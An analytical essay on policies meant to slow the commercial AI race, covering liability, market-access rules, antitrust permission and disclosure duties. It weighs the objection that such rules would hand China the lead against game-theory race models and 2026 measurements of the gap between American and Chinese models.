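# Slowing the commercial AI race without losing national position: liability, market rules, antitrust and disclosure

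## Two races and the objection that the rival would win

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. These companies compete for customers, investment and the best model, and that commercial race rewards speed over caution. The second race is interstate competition, the rivalry between countries, chiefly the United States and China, for economic and military advantage from AI.

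The pressures in the two races come from different sources, though people tend to conflate the races because the same companies take part in both. A company that holds back a finished model for another month of safety testing may lose customers to a competitor that releases in the meantime, and it would face that pressure even if China had no AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order to bring AI into a range of military systems reflects competition between states rather than competition for customers. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes his reasoning that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems whose goals do not quite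 match what people want from them.

Five kinds of policy are meant to slow the commercial race. Market-access rules require any firm, wherever it is based, to meet a condition such as passing a safety test before it sells in a territory. Liability law makes developers pay for harm their models cause, and insurers can then charge careless developers more. Disclosure duties require developers to publish or report information such as safety plans and serious incidents. Antitrust permission lets competitors make safety agreements that competition law might otherwise treat as collusion. Release limits control when a developer may put out a new model or how quickly one model may follow another.

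The standard objection to all five is that they would slow American firms and hand the lead to China. The lead is the time a follower would need to match what the leader can do today, usually counted in months. In September 2026, two days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters "We're leading China in AI" and "frankly I want to keep it that way" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times). A year earlier, Senator Ted Cruz had argued against ordinary regulation, saying the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules.

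Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, makes the objection most forcefully. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) explains it by comparing the AI race to the Cold War. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster. AI is different, on this view, because developers use each generation of models to build the next (recursive self-improvement), so a country that falls behind also has worse tools for catching up. Brose speaks of "losing a lead that is never recoverable". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter." If Brose and Bessent are right, even a small chance of losing the lead could outweigh a good deal of extra safety.

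Some of the people most worried about AI accept much of this. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and wants democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes this passage to dispute it.

In another version of the objection, the race is for adoption. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that China already leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Leavy also argues that tests before release and powers of recall would stifle American open-weight models. A different complaint often accompanies the objection. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", the use of rules to keep out newer competitors. That worry may be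 fair, but it concerns the commercial race and would apply even if China had no frontier developers.

### The objection in four steps

The objection bundles four claims together, and it needs all of them:

1. The measure slows capability progress at home.
2. It slows the rival less.
3. The difference is large compared with the lead.
4. Losing the lead harms the country.

Some arithmetic shows how the first three fit together. Suppose a measure costs home developers *h* months of progress and costs the rival *r* months, and that the lead beforehand is *L* months. Afterwards the lead is *L* − (*h* − *r*). Step 1 is the claim that *h* is above zero, step 2 that *h* is greater than *r*, and step 3 that *h* − *r* is a large share of *L*. This treats the measure as a one-off delay. A measure that lowers the speed of progress goes on costing. Take two sides that had been moving equally fast, and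 a rule that makes one of them 10 percent slower and leaves the other alone. The rule takes 1.2 months off the lead every year, so a lead of six months would last five years. (These figures are invented, but the difference between a delay and a lower speed matters for real policies.)

A policy escapes the objection if any one step fails. Step 1 fails when a law requires a developer to publish a safety plan it has already written, because staff spend some hours on it and no training run is delayed. Step 2 fails when a Chinese developer improves its models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of an American model, because a delay to the American release also delays the copy. Step 3 fails when a policy imposes a two-week hold and the lead is several months. Garekar reports that the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks in June 2026 over cybersecurity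 fears, so it seems to have accepted a delay of that size itself. Step 4 would fail if a Chinese model topped a public ranking in October and lost the place in November, with no change in what either country's army or economy could do.

Five measures might each pass at step 3 even though together they erase the lead. Step 4 hardly depends on the policy. If losing the lead does little harm, the objection fails against every measure. If the harm is as great as Bessent thinks, whether the objection succeeds depends on steps 1 to 3.

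### What the critics attack

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the reasoning behind the objection the "Regulation Sacrifice", a bet that a country can win first and deal with the problems later. Abiri identifies three premises behind this bet. The "low drag" premise is that oversight slows development enough that removing it would make a real difference to speed. The "durable lead" premise is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. The "net security benefit" premise is that getting there first adds more safety than hurried deployment takes away.

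Low drag concerns step 1, the claim that the measure slows progress at home. Abiri's evidence against that claim comes mostly from other industries, such as finance, cars and medicines. One of the few AI examples is IBM's report that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time for clearing third-party data by 58 percent. IBM was describing its own programme, and clearing data is very different from training a frontier model. Abiri also grants that badly designed rules do impose drag, and cites American banking law after the 2008 crisis as an example. The article makes it plausible that a well-made rule need not slow progress at home, but does not establish that this is usually the case.

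Step 2 claims that the rival slows less. Sacks had complained in January 2025 that President Biden's order on AI hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" Abiri answers that China has had binding rules for generative AI since July 2023, and that Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited roughly six months while regulators finished a security assessment. The same article notes that Beijing dropped blanket licensing from the final rules, and that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. Chinese developers therefore do face restraints, but step 2 concerns the effect of the American measure, and China's rules would slow Baidu whatever Congress did. They count against step 2 only if Beijing tightens or loosens them in response to Washington.

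The durable-lead argument is the most awkward of the three because it supports both sides. Abiri notes that earlier gaps closed quickly. On one public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage shrank from 9.3 to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025. If any lead disappears within months, sacrificing safety for one more month of it gains very little, which weakens step 4. But any given delay also uses up a larger share of a short lead, which strengthens step 3.

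Arbel and Tokson reply to step 2 more directly. They write that AI knowledge is "leaky" and that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The release still showed everyone else that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Knowledge also leaks through distillation. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in campaigns by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies leak slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, which they attribute to manufacturing know-how and capital that no one can get from a paper or an online service.

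Leakiness weakens step 2 but does not defeat it. Suppose a follower only copies, and takes four months to copy each advance. If the leader stops for two months, the follower keeps working through what the leader has already done, and the gap narrows to two months. Once the leader resumes, the follower still needs four months to copy each new advance, so the old gap returns. The leader's loss to a pure copier is therefore temporary. Real followers also innovate, as Arbel and Tokson say of Chinese labs after o1, and to that extent the loss lasts.

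An older criticism of the objection concerns who benefits from it. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces how technology companies and defence figures used the rivalry with China to oppose antitrust, privacy and accountability rules well before the current argument about frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing of Congress included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 former senior defence officials signed a letter against antitrust bills, and *Politico* later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. These motives do not settle whether the objection is true. Only one observation in the account bears on the four steps, which is that Beijing was itself tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and expanding its data protection law. It is relevant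 to step 2, with the same limitation as the ERNIE Bot example.

The two sides have also changed since AI Now wrote. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that these companies together build most of the American frontier models. The White House invoked China to argue against them, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sided with the White House.

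Other writers accept that the lead matters but dispute how much slowing down would reduce it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers pacing, or deliberately running frontier research below its top speed while continuing to deploy AI. Against step 1, Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose no time overall. Against step 3, Parrack argues that months of research are the wrong measure, because the American advantage that matters is having about nine times as much computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same level, so it could regain a lead it had given up. This depends on export controls holding and on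 nobody stealing the models in the meantime.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes nearly the opposite view of step 3, arguing that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter than that. The two views concern slowdowns of different lengths. A modest slowdown may fit within the lead but a long one cannot, so Lifland wants a deal under which China slows down too. Such a deal is an attempt to make step 2 fail by agreement, and it will be hard to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and the Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed think that American advocates of slowing down and of speeding up share the aim of containing China.

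### Whether losing the lead would matter

Step 4 divides even people who agree on the rest. Amodei accepts it on military grounds, arguing that a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that this argument leaves out most of the steps between a lead and domination, including what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. Drones also require minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines, and one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more of its factories. Bauschard grants that a specific gap could be serious, such as a Chinese ability to attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair.

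Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that either side can win the race for good. A lasting victory, they argue, would mean permanently disabling the other side, and much of China's nuclear force is off any network that an AI could attack. They still think a lead is worth having, as it is in any competitive industry. Abiri argues that net security also depends on the new dangers a country takes on when it rushes ahead without safeguards. An overwhelming lead might itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent.

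Most of this depends on recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson concede that it is the one thing that might produce a lasting lead. But they expect diminishing returns and think hardware and electricity will eventually limit progress, so a follower would catch up soon after its own models began to improve themselves. Brose assumes the reverse. Since Arbel and Tokson's essay appeared in May 2026, AI has come to play a larger part in building its successors, and Amodei credits this with much faster progress since the summer. That makes Brose's scenario harder to dismiss, but it doesn't settle whether a country that starts the same process a few months late would stay behind for good.

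The officials who hold step 4 most firmly have not treated every concession to China as a loss, either. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Bessent described a planned dialogue with Beijing on how to test advanced models before release, along with a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Trump had agreed to the reporting channel in September, but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

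## What game-theory models say about slowing one country's firms

Step 2 of the objection, that a domestic rule slows the rival less, depends partly on how the rival responds. A foreign developer that sees American firms slow down might press its advantage, or it might take a little more care because winning has become easier. Researchers usually study such questions with game theory. They write down what each competitor wants and can choose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

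Most of these models assume that a developer who takes more precautions moves more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on the same assumption to argue that countries should not race. Abiri's criticism of the "low drag" premise applies to this assumption too.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.5 scores 0.1 and loses to a team with capability 0.4 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.2. The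 chance of disaster is then 80 percent.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When *µ* is large, cutting corners gains a team very little.

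How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

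If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. When the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up must drop its own to *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster | Three teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 |
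|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | 67% |
| Their own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 75% |

(These formulas hold for small *µ*. At larger values some or all winners choose complete safety, and the risk is lower.)

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. In the no-information case, going from three teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 80 percent. Halving the enmity among three teams lowers the risk from 67 to 33 percent. But if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

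In the 2013 model, the race is safest when nobody knows where anybody stands. That would count against disclosure duties, but the result does not carry over neatly to other models. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds two opposing effects when states learn about each other's capabilities. They may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. The margin Δ has a similar effect in the 2013 model, where a leader with a wide margin can be careful and still win. A rule that narrowed the margin without also setting a minimum level of safety would push the winner towards more risk.

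### Two home firms and one foreign firm

Armstrong and colleagues treat all teams alike, but their model is easy to adapt to a rule that binds only some of them. The numbers below illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real companies.

Firms A and B are at home and firm F is abroad. No firm knows any firm's capability, including its own. *µ* is 1, and every firm has enmity 1 towards every other, including A and B towards each other. F draws its capability from the same range as A and B, so the home country has no lead to give up. The rule requires a safety level of at least two-thirds.

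With no rule, all three firms choose a safety level of one-third. With a floor for the home firms only, A and B choose exactly the minimum, since they would go lower if it were legal. F then decides how far below the floor to go. If it goes lower by *d*, it wins with probability 1/3 + *d* − *d*³/3, and its system works with probability 2/3 − *d*. The product of these probabilities is largest when *d* is about 0.16.

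| | No rule | Floor for A and B only | Floor for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level of A and B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Safety level of F | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| A or B finishes first | 67% | 51% | 67% |
| F finishes first | 33% | 49% | 33% |
| Disaster, whoever finishes first | 67% | 41% | 33% |
| A or B finishes first without disaster | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| F finishes first without disaster | 11% | 25% | 22% |

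The rival-wins objection is right that the home-only floor helps F win, raising its share of wins from a third to nearly half. But the risk of disaster falls by 25 points, and the home country ends up with a working system more often. This is partly because F becomes more careful when it doesn't have to cut as many corners to beat A and B. A floor for all three firms restores the home firms' share of wins and lowers the risk further, but it needs someone who can enforce it abroad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race to the bottom is hard to regulate beyond a sovereign state's borders.

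If a tougher home-only floor requires A and B to be completely safe, the risk of disaster drops to 19 percent, but F wins 63 percent of the time.

These results depend heavily on how F behaves. If F ignores the home-only floor of two-thirds and stays at one-third, it wins 65 percent of races and the risk of disaster is 55 percent, which is still better than with no rule. If F takes no precautions whatever the others do, the floor raises the risk of disaster from 89 to 93 percent and lowers the chance of a safe home win from 11 to 7 percent. This is because the rule's main effect is then to give more wins to F, which is certain to cause a disaster if it wins. The objection is therefore strongest when the rival is reckless and fairly weak when the rival also fears a disaster.

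*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. In the game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, a race lasts nine rounds on average, and unsafe moves add to a risk of losing everything at the end. The finding fits the idea that F would relax a little once ahead. But participants often chose unsafe moves even at the highest level of risk, and in this game the risk falls only on the player who takes it. Volunteers in a short game may also behave very differently from companies with investors and governments behind them.

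### When a rule helps and when it hurts

In some models, even a rule that binds everyone can do harm. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds in which unsafe developers move *v* times as fast as safe ones but, with probability *p*, suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour has the higher payoff.

In a short race for a prize that dwarfs ordinary earnings, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if *p* is below 1 − 1/*v*, where *p* is the probability that skipping safety ends in disaster and *v* is an unsafe developer's speed relative to a safe one's. But developers who copy more successful rivals end up choosing safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). This second threshold is higher because an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize. With *v* = 1.5, the thresholds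 are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety anyway, so a rule adds nothing. Between the thresholds, a rule helps because developers race even though they would all be better off being safe. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues conclude that a rule does harm because the extra speed is worth the risk.

That last conclusion is less worrying for regulation than it sounds, because welfare in the model is the average payoff of the racers and excludes harm to people outside the race. Counting those people would make a one-in-three chance of disaster look much worse. Two other results seem more useful. Adding developers widens the middle zone where a rule helps, and in a short race it removes the zone where they would choose safety without one. If the prize is far off, developers can be too cautious even for their own interests, and strict monitoring makes this worse.

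A rule's effect also depends on whom it covers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. A weak standard for the specialists alone can backfire, but suitable standards for both can leave both better off than no regulation, since each can then count on the other to do its part. The model supports the three-firm floor only indirectly, because its players are supplier and customer rather than rivals in two countries.

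### Home labs with a foreign follower

Most models include competing firms or competing states, but not both. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms, finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms moves those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

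Two papers by the economist Li Gan come closest to modelling firms within competing states. Both use a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In that scenario, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that period if nobody slows down. These inputs are judgements, so the comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages themselves.

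*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) starts with three labs in one country and no foreign rival. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab will accept another month of delay only if it cuts the total hazard by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three labs, this threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule for all three, it would be 0.25 percent, because one of them wins the prize either way and the rule is based on the whole hazard.

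A lab that slows down alone therefore achieves little. If it cuts its research share from 50 percent to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. The same restriction on all three lowers the risk to 6 percent. This favors rules over pledges, but it leaves out China.

The companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a foreign follower six months behind and treats the home labs as a single leader. The follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has learned. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so catching up takes longer than six months. In the simplest version, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader halts. The paper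 takes a catch-up time of 12 months as an input from the AI Futures Project, and Gan infers from it that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months, so the catch-up time depends heavily on how much Chinese labs rely on copying.

The follower changes which home rules look good. The common rule that would be best for the three labs without a follower would let the follower overtake them after about 14 months. The table gives the global probability of catastrophe under several home policies while the follower runs at full speed.

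| Home policy | If the danger ends when one country finishes | If both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research continuing | 29% | 94% |
| A quarter of computing power for safety, taken from customer services | 57% | 99% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |

In the middle column, the cap on risk does worse than no rule. It slows the home labs late in the process, giving the follower time to catch up just when models are most capable and most dangerous. The safety quota does better because it takes computing power from services to customers, so research continues at full speed and the lead is unchanged. Step 1 of the objection relies on the usual link between safety and speed, which doesn't hold for the quota. The quota would presumably cost the labs revenue, which the model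 leaves out.

The good results for home-only rules in the middle column assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for example with a defensive system. Without that assumption, as the right-hand column shows, the pause improves the result only from 99 to 94 percent. The model also puts the follower's research and safety programme on a fixed path, so the follower cannot respond to a home rule by racing harder or easing off. This limitation matters more for step 2. Gan acknowledges that the model does not solve for labs and governments together. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a voluntary regulator for developers, likewise leaves open what happens if a state presses its own firms to ignore the regulator.

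### Whether the rival would slow down too

Models with two players capture how each responds to the other, but they leave out the home industry. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and danger arises once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of it. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between.

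In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races until it draws level. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond safety knowledge, then stops and waits until safety knowledge or the follower catches up. It knowingly lets its lead shrink because a disaster would end its own profits. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. This favours disclosure duties that cover unreleased models.

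Seeing a rival's actions sooner does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement seems to be about whether restraint reduces the risk. Holding back doesn't spare a firm the disaster if its rival will go ahead regardless, but it can lower the risk if the rival can see the pause and match it.

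Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the conditions for such matching in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot if all act responsibly, lose a lot if all are careless, gain little by cheating, and suffer little if others cheat. The rival-wins objection amounts to the claim that being cheated would do the United States enormous harm. A short pause or an easily reversible rule reduces that potential harm.

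The size of the gap also matters between states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models when a state deploys a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off deploying unless it catches up with the leader. That gives the objection some support, since a domestic rule that let the laggard catch up could trigger the unsafe deployment it was meant to prevent. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) describes a possible deal in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology in return. When the rewards of coming first are high, the deal works only for some sizes of gap.

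In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a joint 12-month pause carries a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, barely lower than the 29 percent for a pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause can last longer, and 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so after two years a follower that cheated would need less than six months to catch up, compared with 12 at the start. With the paper's illustrative monitoring costs, the two countries would stop finding the agreement worthwhile after about 19 months.

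### The assumptions that drive the results

The risk in these models depends heavily on the prize for coming first. In the 2013 model, the winner takes everything. Gan's three-lab model rewards a lead less sharply. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and halving the strength of this effect lowers the risk under racing from 75 to 49 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them. Real commercial races may be less fierce than these models imply if customers can easily switch to next month's better model, though a race to self-improving AI might be fiercer.

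Knowledge of rivals' positions also matters, as the information results show. Real firms fall between the modeled cases because they can test a competitor's public model within hours of release but can only guess at which models the competitor uses internally.

The assumption most relevant to policy is how much speed a firm gives up for each gain in safety. Armstrong and colleagues assume a one-for-one trade-off, so any binding minimum safety standard must slow a firm down. Publishing a safety plan, buying insurance and delaying a release by six months would all count as the same kind of sacrifice, differing only in size. The three-firm example makes the same assumption, so it cannot show a safety rule that doesn't slow firms down.

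These models also tend to assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes this about the 2013 model, in which all firms get zero if anything goes wrong. That assumption fits a loss of control over AI but not a faulty product that ruins one company. Liability law works by making the careless firm bear more of the loss, so a model with equal losses cannot represent it.

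These models don't establish how much a real Chinese developer fears an accident, or whether it answers to its customers or to Beijing. The 2013 model covers a single race, with no earlier accidents to learn from and no customers who prefer a more reliable product. The size of the lead is also an input, either drawn at random or taken from forecasters, even though it can change the case for or against a rule that binds only domestic firms.

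## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

How much the United States can slow down without losing its lead over China depends on how long that lead is. Researchers estimate it by giving American and Chinese models the same tests and working out how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current results. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight months.

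### From test scores to months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the latest estimates of the gap, made on December 3. It uses scores from the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October to rate old and new models on one scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private), had reached that level 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 has since raised the best American score to 368.

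The 93-day figure depends partly on when Raschka counted. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears, and then it will drop. This makes it easy to mistake the growth before a Chinese release for a widening American lead, and the drop afterward for the collapse of that lead. Gaps measured at release are easier to compare. Kimi K3, the previous model, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July 2026, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

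On its own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research institute Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight points. Those two figures are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, because at that rate eight points take almost seven months.

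One model in Epoch's data helps explain the difference. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Counting back to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, gives a lag of five months. But Gemini was about two points ahead, which is equivalent to more than six weeks of progress. Counting back to the first American model that matches or beats a Chinese one therefore tends to understate the gap. The scores are also imprecise. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, includes the scores of both GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

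Another approach compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured as the time a person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the gap would close in about 11 months, though small errors in either rate would change that estimate a lot.

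Older figures are mainly useful as history. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap, citing Stanford's AI Index. This percentage is little help here because closing the gap could take a week or a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

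### Government evaluations

Two government bodies run their own tests: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and level with GPT-5.

CAISI assigns each model *i* an ability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro has an ability of 800 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

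Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

Both bodies also test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, which matters for national security regardless of the market. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks and the longer one from simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's October model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Barry's *Open-weight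 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October, reached a similar figure and found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model.

| Estimate | Made in | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models on a general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, open-weight models by length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
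| UK AISI, open-weight models on cyberattacks | July 2026, broadly unchanged in December | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 across several fields | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 on cyberattacks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro across several fields | May 2026 | 8 months |

### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from using different tests. By DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was two months behind rather than eight. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and included some nonpublic tests. Developers can tune their models for a public test, and its questions can end up in training data by accident.

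GLM-5.2 also did much better on public tests than on private ones. It scored 91 percent against GPT-5.5's 96 on a public set of science questions, and 75 against 81 on a public set of programming problems. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 42 against 78. Practice does not explain all of this contrast, since a test on which every model scores above 90 percent cannot show a large gap. But *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, found the same pattern more widely, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

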